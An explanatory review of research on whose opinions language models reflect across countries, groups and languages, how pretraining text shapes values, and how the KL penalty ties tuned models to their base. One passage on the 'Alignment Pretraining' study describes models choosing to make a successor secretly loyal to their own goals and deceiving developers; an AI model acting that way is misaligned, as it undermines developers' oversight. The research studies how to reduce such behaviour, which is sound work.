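Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, on subjects from guns to privacy. The models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and included both base and tuned models. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer letters ("A", "B" and so on) with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

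Their score takes the order of the options into account. Say a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second option is one step away, out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that always picks the last scores 0. A score of 1 means the model's answers match the group's exactly.

None of the models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups resembled the public more than any model did, and most models were about as far from it as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Here are some of the scores for OpenAI's davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, a tuned one:

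| Group of Americans | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models were closest to people with low incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic affiliation. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-paid and well-educated people. In the table, the tuned models are less similar than the base models to both liberals and conservatives, but the drop is larger for conservatives.

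Scores fell across the board largely because text-davinci-003's answers had almost no variation. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, including approval of Joe Biden, and no group of Americans is that unanimous. On contentious subjects it tended to give the most common answer among liberals and moderates, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature. The lean wasn't uniform, since the same model's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives, and AI21's tuned model behaved much like its base models.

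Later work on political tests broadly agrees. The literature review in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites a study by Rozado in which most chat models leaned left while their base versions were comparatively neutral. But as with the two camps in the bypass town, a model split between opposed authors would also score as neutral.

The education skew also appears outside politics. *Implicit bias in digital health* compared models' answers with public attitudes to health around the world and found a closer match for people with more education and higher incomes.

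### Countries and cultures

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied a similar method to whole countries. They put 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey to a single Anthropic model, tuned with RLHF and constitutional AI. They scored the similarity between its answers and each country's as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures the gap between two probability distributions. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

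A model's opinions can differ widely from those of even the most similar country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, one model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative surveys. The Inglehart–Welzel map, a common summary of such surveys, places each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. All five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three most recent models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to the real ones for 71–81% of countries and territories.

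In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked whether the resemblance extends to psychology. They noted that psychologists have long relied on research participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies, who are unusual by world standards. They put World Values Survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

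They then measured how well the model's answers correlated with each country's average answers, and compared the results with an existing index of cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries with data, the correlation was −0.70, so the model's answers tended to match a country's less closely the more that country differed culturally from the United States. Similarity was also correlated with national wealth (0.85) and the share of people online (0.69). These traits are correlated with each other, so the figures can't show which of them matters.

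Two further tests used psychological tasks. In the first, the model saw three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picked the two that belong together. It could pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, or with shampoo because they are used together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair by category, and so did the model. Its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

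The second task was to list ten ways an average person might complete "I am…". The model mostly listed personal traits, as Westerners do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. The English prompt weakens this result. If the model inferred from it that the writer spoke English, it would presumably have described an average English speaker.

When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey answers from the first comparison to a few underlying dimensions, the model stood apart from every country on two of them. So even that comparison doesn't show that the model thinks like an American, though the countries closest to it were Western.

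### Whether newer models show the same pattern

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the United States was the best-matched country across all its models by a wide margin. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a larger comparison by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, which covered seven models and 64 countries. In that comparison, the best matches were the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and the worst were Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

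So the regional pattern outlasted the first generation of chatbots. Whether it holds for the latest models is harder to say, because much recent work tests how well models can answer on behalf of a named country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) gives GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models 101 survey questions to answer for one of 13 countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus with surveys of 40 countries. The models place countries about where recent surveys do but are poor at tracking how those countries' values have changed.

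Better prompts help models match a country's survey results. Eren and Cook (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, used software to search for the most effective wording, and it often did better than prompts written by hand. But a model that can describe Egyptian opinion accurately may still give answers closer to Scandinavian opinion when the prompt doesn't mention Egypt.

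The evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models resemble Chinese people. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He et al., 2026) found that Western models ranked "Autonomy" highest among social values while Chinese models favoured "Harmony". *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han et al., 2026) also found distinct cultural outlooks in ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot. But *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how models translate Chinese policy documents, cites an evaluation in which the developers' alignment strategy was a better explanation than nationality for how the models grouped.

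Czolgowski and Iyasele tested the guess directly with small models from the United States, Poland and China. They asked one question, how important God is in the respondent's life on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered it 100 times for each of 63 personas defined by country, sex, age and education. Poland was missing from the survey wave they used, so they substituted Slovakia. In the table, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible match.

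| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models did best on its home country, and Qwen, the Chinese model, did worst of all on Chinese personas. Over half of Chinese respondents chose 1, while Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8.

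One question about religion can't settle much, and the paper's description of Gemma doesn't match its table. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, including the Chinese ones. But the average Chinese answer was 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would be more than 0.4 away in the table's units, about twice the distance the table reports. The Qwen result doesn't have this problem, and it is still a fair warning against inferring a model's values from where its developer is based.

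### Language

An ideal base model would treat the language of a question as a strong clue about the writer. Given a question in Russian, it would put nearly all the weight on people who write Russian, so its answers should move toward Russian opinion. Durmus and colleagues tested this by asking a model questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, using translations that native speakers had checked. The model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. In Russian, they were still closer to the answers of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

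Naming the country worked better, but it led the model to exaggerate. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model originally gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. This rose to 73.9% when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer. Only about 31% of Russians give that answer. Another 42% say such sex is acceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 0.5%.

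Training a model on text in a language doesn't guarantee that its answers will match those of the language's speakers. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared four models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. All four were closer to the Americans, with an average score of 59 out of 100 for Americans and 47 for Egyptians. The gap was smallest for AceGPT-Chat, a model adapted to Arabic, but mainly because it matched Americans less well than the other models did. It matched Egyptians about as well as they did. On a stricter version of the score, AceGPT-Chat was slightly closer to Egyptians (29.7) than to Americans (27.7).

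Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model can be good at a language without representing the views of the people who speak it. They compared models with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, where text is much less scarce than in, say, Burmese.

The language of a prompt changes some answers. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged the same description of depression to be more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, as bilingual people had been in an earlier study. Personality scores varied less between languages. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* gave GPT-4o a standard personality questionnaire 100 times in each of six languages, with broadly similar results. In every language it scored high on the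 "lie scale", which detects people who claim to behave better than anyone does. This seems to reflect the manners of an assistant more than any national character.

### Online activity, age and gender

Atari and colleagues' figure of 0.69 for internet access concerns whole countries. *Implicit bias in digital health* compares individuals, and found that models matched the health attitudes of internet users better than those of people who are offline. This fits the idea that models reflect whoever writes online, but internet users also tend to be younger, richer and better educated. None of these studies compared people who post a lot with people who only read, the difference that matters most for a corpus.

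All the models Santurkar and colleagues tested matched the opinions of people over 65 poorly, along with those of widowed people and frequent churchgoers. One possible explanation is pretraining text, since few older people use sites like Reddit. Another is that almost none of the contractors who gave OpenAI feedback were over 65, though this can't explain the poor match in base models.

The evidence about gender is the most limited. Gender is a standard category in these surveys, but none of the main findings of the four best-known studies concerns it. The surveys also don't show whether Wikipedia's mostly male editorship affects models' opinions.

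### Why a model can look like whoever answers most evenly

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) argues that much of this evidence may be an artefact. The study gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey. The questions ask about plain facts, such as the person's sex, whether they have health insurance, and whether they gave birth in the past year. Some questions split people much more evenly than others. Sex is close to 50–50, while hardly anyone has recently given birth.

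The models' answers didn't follow this pattern. How evenly a model spread its probability across the options depended on the model and hardly at all on the question. Much of this came from a bias toward the option labelled "A". Every model showed the bias, especially the small ones, and it persisted when "A" wasn't listed first. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

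To remove the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. The base models' answers then became nearly uniform across the options, regardless of the question or the model's size. This may be because "Question, A, B, Answer:" usually introduces an exam on the web, and each letter is about equally likely to be correct in an exam. A base model that predicts exam papers well would therefore give each letter about the same probability.

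A model that splits its answers evenly looks closer to whichever group is more divided. Suppose a town asks whether the library should open on Sundays. Students split 55 to 45 in favour, and pensioners 90 to 10. A model that gives each option 50% on every question scores 0.95 with the students and 0.60 with the pensioners on Santurkar and colleagues' measure. A researcher might conclude that the model represents young people, even though its answers don't depend on the question.

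Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys that Santurkar, Durmus and their colleagues had used. The more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the closer the models appeared to be to that group. Base models had most resembled low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic Americans, and these groups gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers in theirs. The poor match with older people may therefore mean only that older people agree with one another more.

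Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held up under different prompts and shuffled answer options. This deals with the worry that models favor the letter "A", but not the worry that they spread their answers evenly across the options, because the evenness remains after shuffling.

A better defence is that the objection applies mostly to base models. A tuned model that gives one option 99% is far from an even split, and so is the Anthropic model that gave a strong economy 1.35%. Tuned models did vary more from question to question in the census test, but after the correction their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which did best, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions. An assistant has no sex and no insurance, though, so an even answer to such questions seems reasonable and may be weak evidence of its views on immigration.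 There was also some sign that tuning brought the largest models closer to the human answers. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the test would be worth repeating on current ones.

The word-pairing and "I am" tasks in *Which Humans?* require answers in words, not letters, so a preference for "A" is unlikely to explain why a model groups hair with beard.

### When models answer in their own words

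People usually ask chatbots open rather than multiple-choice questions, such as whether to move in with a partner, and get several paragraphs in reply. Wang and others, cited by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found that the letter a tuned model favours often differs from the answer it writes out. Nair and Wang found a similar gap between a model's choices and its arguments on everyday dilemmas.

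Refusals are one source of the gap. Developers train assistants to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but in Santurkar and colleagues' multiple-choice test, tuned models refused as little as 1–2% of the time. Asked about sex outside marriage, the Anthropic model wrote "Depends on the situation", then added that as an AI system it makes no moral judgments. Only the first part of that reply counts toward a survey score. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether their results carry over to conversation, though they cite some earlier work in which a liberal lean did.

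Researchers can also ask a model to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found these estimates matched human answers better than letter probabilities or repeated sampling did. Models that could describe a group's opinions well often failed to reproduce them when answering as one person at a time. Asking for percentages is clearly a better way to find out what a model knows about people than using letter probabilities, but it measures that knowledge rather than the model's own default answers.

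### Resemblance and its causes

Even if every score were sound, it would show only whom a model resembles, not why. Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that WEIRD people wrote most of the training text, while Czolgowski and Iyasele also point to RLHF, which favours WEIRD assumptions when most raters come from WEIRD societies. In Durmus and colleagues' study, both causes would favour similar populations, because most of the pretraining text was in English and most of the human feedback came from North Americans. They found that the amount of RLHF made little difference to whom the model resembled. This fits an origin in the corpus, but it is weak evidence because they didn't vary the corpus.

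A model can resemble a group that contributed almost nothing to its training text. Uruguay was one of the two countries closest to the model in *Which Humans?*, but Uruguayans are unlikely to have written a large share of the web. More likely, they happen to answer many survey questions as Americans and Europeans do.

Base models should be more informative, since they haven't been through post-training. But the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested most resembled Americans with lower incomes and less education, whereas people who write online are, if anything, unusually educated. Those are also the results that the evenness objection undermines most. Another study of pretrained models, by Arora and others, found that they captured some differences in values between cultures but matched the surveys only weakly, according to *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority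 world*. To find out what the corpus contributes, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the training the same.

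## If the corpus changes, do the model's values change?

Researchers have tested whether the corpus shapes a model's values by training copies of one model on different text and comparing their answers. They have used partisan news, harmful web pages and stories about AI systems. Models trained only on old books provide a rougher test.

### Partisan news and partisan Reddit

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of roughly equal size. Three came from news outlets and three from Reddit, and each set of three had a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a central collection. The researchers used a classifier to remove hateful text so that they would not create hateful models.

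They then gave each model the 62 statements of the political compass test, which scores respondents from −10 to 10 on a social scale, from liberal to conservative, and an economic scale, from left to right. GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and a second program judged whether the reply agreed. RoBERTa predicts missing words rather than the next word, so it filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement".

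Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Feng and colleagues also tried to push RoBERTa to an extreme position by training it on more partisan text for more rounds. Its social score moved somewhat but didn't approach either end of the scale, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

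Another comparison used the same types of source but split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models ended up further from the centre after training on the later text. This suggests that a model can pick up a change in the public mood from the same kinds of outlets and forums.

Some of the difference between the partisan versions of RoBERTa remained after the researchers trained them on identical examples to recognise hate speech, though the gaps were small. The two left-leaning versions scored about 90 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people, and the two right-leaning versions scored 88 and 89. On hate speech against white people, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 87 and the one trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 85.

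The direction of these shifts is easier to trust than their size, because the political compass test is a weak way to measure them. Its critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it concentrates on Western debates. Its two scores also can't describe someone who is liberal about drugs and conservative about immigration.

### Supreme Court cases

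Continued pretraining shows what happens when a finished model is trained on more of one kind of text, but not whether a model's opinions match those in the trillions of tokens it was first trained on. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) looks for that match directly.

They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. An existing survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. In one case, the Court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. Of the respondents, 53.6% agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

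For each case, the researchers searched five public pretraining corpora for documents containing relevant keywords. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the average rating as the corpus's "opinion". They also asked each of eight tuned models each question 30 times and recorded how often its answers agreed with the Court. Then they measured how well these figures correlated across the 32 cases.

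The models' opinions matched those in the pretraining corpus better than those of the public. Two versions of OLMo, the forerunner of Olmo 3, correlated at 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, the corpus the Allen Institute trained them on. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the surveyed public, Democrats or Republicans. The researchers also found no significant match with the opinions in the models' post-training data.

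OLMo provides the best evidence because it is the only model in the study whose exact corpus the researchers could search. For the others, they used the closest public substitute, if there was one, and the results are less clear. Llama 3 70B correlated with its substitute corpus at 0.53 and with Democrats at 0.48, a difference that could be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. BLOOMZ, which was trained on text in many languages, matched none of the corpora.

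OpenAI's GPT-4o also matched Dolma better than any group of people, although OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's training data. Perhaps large web corpora carry much the same opinions, so a model that matches one will match the others. But part of the match could come from the method, because a language model rated the documents. Any tendency it shares with the tested models would raise every correlation. Xu and colleagues compared its ratings with their own for 80 documents and found a rank correlation of 0.68, which is respectable but doesn't rule out this effect.

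We would expect a perfect match across 32 questions if the corpus caused the opinions, but that match would still be a correlation and wouldn't prove causation.

### Labelling, rewriting and adding text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of using human preferences during pretraining. The best was conditional training, an early method that adds labels to the text without changing it. A reward model scores the training text, and the language model learns to predict the text given its score. After training, the developer can ask for high-scoring continuations.

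In the formula for the ideal base model, the score is another piece of context, like the mention of the school run in the bypass example. The offensive authors stay in the corpus, but a prompt that specifies a good score gives them very little weight. Conditional training cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, which Korbak and colleagues describe as learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. Their models were small, with around 100 million parameters.

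In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the text itself and used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A model then rewrote harmful pages so that the facts came with an explanation. In their example, the original was a photo archive's page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, which ended with an invitation to join the conversation. The rewritten version is a dialogue in which a parent explains lynching to a child. For the worst pages, they generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those into short moral lessons.

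The researchers measured how often each model went along with harmful requests, known as the attack success rate. For base models, the rate was 44% after ordinary pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. Safety tuning then brought all the models close to zero, so at that point the pretraining seemed to make no difference. But when the researchers tuned the models a little more on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, the rate rose to 38.8% for the ordinary model and only to about 8% for the safety-pretrained one.

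They used this last test to see what each ingredient contributed:

| Pretraining text | Attack success after the mathematics tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above plus warning tags on harmful passages | about 8% |

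Removing every harmful page made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The last row partly reflects tuning, because the researchers also put tagged examples into those models' tuning data. Judging by the other rows, changing the corpus alone roughly halved the rate.

The most direct test of whether changing the corpus changes a model's behaviour varied the text about AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text, except that other pages replaced the documents a blocklist flagged as being about AI (9.3% of the pretraining text). The remaining two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which AI systems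 behave badly for one model and well for the other.

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it and asked it to choose between two actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in some of the questions but not others.

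| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions with similar synthetic documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column matters because the synthetic documents come close to teaching to the test, with about 2,800 of each kind for every question they covered. Only the effect of the good examples carried over to questions the documents did not cover.

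All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the one with good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of the effect survived. The effect of the bad examples disappeared, and that model behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, possibly because seeing a lot of bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target.

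The models were small and answered two-option questions, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each kind. They left out the long reinforcement learning stage that most recent assistants go through, and the safety examples in their post-training mostly covered misuse by people rather than AI systems deceiving their developers. Post-training that targeted such deception might have closed more of the gap.

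Timing also mattered. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, worked nearly as well after post-training as spreading them throughout (15.2% bad choices compared with 13.2%). In the base models, adding them late had the larger effect. The weighted average of authors ignores timing, since it counts a token the same whenever the model sees it. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the model always learned from the partisan text last, so the same text scattered through ordinary pretraining might have changed the model less.

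### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a given year learns from a different population of authors, most of whom are dead. Developers have built several such models, mainly to study forecasting and history. The natural experiment they provide is rough because old text differs from the web in subject, genre and spelling as well as authorship.

The largest such model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text, which is the right comparison for a study of values. They compared the two models on language, arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, but not on values. Asking both the same moral questions would be a useful addition.

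In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie moral questions, though they were studying the people who talked to it. They turned old polling questions into sentences to complete, such as one about whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paid job when her husband can support the household. Each of 240 British and American participants tried to predict how either talkie or GPT-5.5 would complete the sentences, and also chatted with that model.

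Before and after getting answers from talkie or GPT-5.5, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Something in talkie's answers evidently lowered participants' opinion of the 1920s. This is only indirect evidence about talkie's values, and the researchers chose the 12 questions from about 420 partly because they were relevant in both periods. The two models also differ in size, style and tuning, so the date of the text can't explain the whole difference.

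*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) examines prejudice in models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and made up contradictory numbers. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The paper notes that the first prompt names the topic, so the result shows that the prejudice is easy to draw out but is weak evidence of what the models write by default. The result is also based on a single sample from each model.

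It is hard to tell how much of an old corpus's outlook survives post-training, because the usual methods reintroduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers. An earlier, smaller version wrote in bulleted lists after that stage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Every answer in its tuning data uses only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples. They tested the model's general ability and its knowledge of events after 1913, neither of which concerns values.

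"The people of the past" in TypewriterLM's corpus are mostly people whose books ended up in Harvard Library. The library's digitised books make up 97.7% of the corpus, debates in the British Parliament 0.36%, and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, 0.07%. Court records are among the few places where the speech of servants and labourers from that period was written down. *Chronologic* (2026), which proposes a way to test how well models represent the past, cautions that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. If a version of TypewriterLM expressed very conservative views on marriage, that would be good evidence about the books Harvard kept, but much weaker evidence about what most people thought in 1900.

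### The text or the author?

These experiments leave little doubt that changing the text can change a model's answers, sometimes by a lot. They provide less evidence about whether it matters who wrote the text.

Training treats a token the same whoever wrote it, so changing the mix of authors can change the model only if groups of people write differently enough about the same subjects and in the same kinds of places.

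Feng and colleagues sorted their text by the politics of the outlet or forum, and politics was also what they measured in the model. Left-leaning Reddit users may well be younger or more urban than right-leaning ones, but the experiment can't show whether age would matter once politics was fixed. The safety experiments are even less relevant to this question, because much of the text they added came from other language models.

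*Alignment Pretraining* also gives a reason to doubt that values pass directly from author to model. Using a blocklist to remove text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers, made the model behave better, though the writers of those stories presumably disapprove of murder. The model seems to have learned how AI systems behave in stories and applied it when told that it was an AI. An author's text can therefore move a model away from the author's own values.

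Training a model on old text changes who the authors are, but it also changes nearly everything else. Models built for a particular country or region have the same problem, because the language, subjects and sources change along with the authors.

A cleaner test would be to take posts from the same sites on the same subjects, divide them by something known about the writers, such as gender or education, and train otherwise identical models on each half. If the models gave the same answers to questions about values, the skews described earlier would matter mainly because different groups write about different subjects and in different genres, and developers could correct for that with mixing weights. If the answers differed, developers would need to know who wrote the text to correct for the skews.

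The compute required is an obstacle. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The paper's late-stage results suggest an experiment that needs less compute, since half a billion tokens at the end of training were enough to change behaviour. But text whose writers are known is scarce, and the effect of who wrote a text would probably be much subtler than the effect of thousands of documents written to make a point.

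## How does the KL penalty tie a tuned model to its starting point?

In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, most of the effect of the documents about well-behaved AI survived post-training. One possible reason is the KL penalty, which lowers a model's training score as its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier version of itself. The best possible tuned model is then a compromise between the raters' preferences and the earlier model's probabilities. If the earlier model carries habits from the people who wrote its pretraining text, some of those habits should pass into the assistant. How many depends on how heavily the developer weights the penalty and which earlier model it refers to.

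### Reward minus distance

In the earlier example of a user who asks whether to quit a job, suppose the model replies with a lecture on loyalty 80% of the time and a question about savings 20% of the time. Raters who compare the two replies prefer the question 73% of the time.

The developer first turns these choices into scores, called rewards. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the odds of preferring one reply to another are *e* (about 2.72) raised to the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 means an even split and a gap of 1 means a 73 to 27 split, so the lecture can have a reward of 0 and the question a reward of 1.

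Reinforcement learning then looks for the probabilities π that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a copy of the starting model that stays fixed during training. The KL divergence, the measure from the tea and coffee example, is used here to measure how far the tuned model is from the reference. The number β (beta) sets how heavily that gap is penalized. The table shows scores for four candidate models at two values of β.

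| Chance of the savings question | Average reward | KL from the reference | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 73% (the raters' share) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 0.84 |

At β = 1, the best of the four moves only part of the way toward the raters' preferences, while at β = 0.1 the best one gives no weight to anyone who preferred the lecture.

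A formula gives the best model exactly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* is r(x, y), and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any candidate π and work out its KL divergence from π*, which is the average of log π − log π* over the candidate's own answers. Substituting the formula for π* gives

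KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − average reward / β + KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the quantity to maximize. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the candidate π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* scores higher than every other candidate.

In the example with β = 1, the lecture's weight stays at 0.8 and the question's rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54. The lecture's share is 0.8 out of 1.34, or 60%, although most raters preferred the question. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is *e* to the tenth power, about 22,000, and the question comes up 99.98% of the time, even though 27% of raters liked the lecture.

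Two answers with the same reward also keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever β is. Suppose the assistant illustrates its advice with an imaginary worker, and raters don't care whether she is a nurse or an engineer. The ideal tuned model will choose nurses and engineers in the same proportion as the reference did. Much of what a corpus's writers contributed is probably of this kind, because raters compare replies on a few noticeable qualities and ignore the rest.

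*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that an answer with zero probability in the reference model would stay at zero. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but the probability of a whole reply can be so small that its difference from zero hardly matters.

### Prior and evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, which revises a belief by multiplying its prior odds by the strength of new evidence to get posterior odds. The reference model is the prior, and it favours the lecture by 4 to 1. The reward is the evidence, and at β = 1 it favours the question by 2.72 to 1. Dividing 4 by 2.72 gives posterior odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the lecture, which is the 60% above.

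If the reference is an ideal base model, the prior is the weighted average of the corpus's authors, and the update amounts to reweighting them. Suppose 80 authors always lecture about loyalty and 20 always ask about savings. Each of the 20 then counts 2.72 times as much as before at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as much at β = 0.1.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because the developer picks β and so chooses how strong the evidence is. Setting β to 0.1 is like hearing the same witness ten times and treating each hearing as independent. Korbak and his co-authors acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain why, in other researchers' RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

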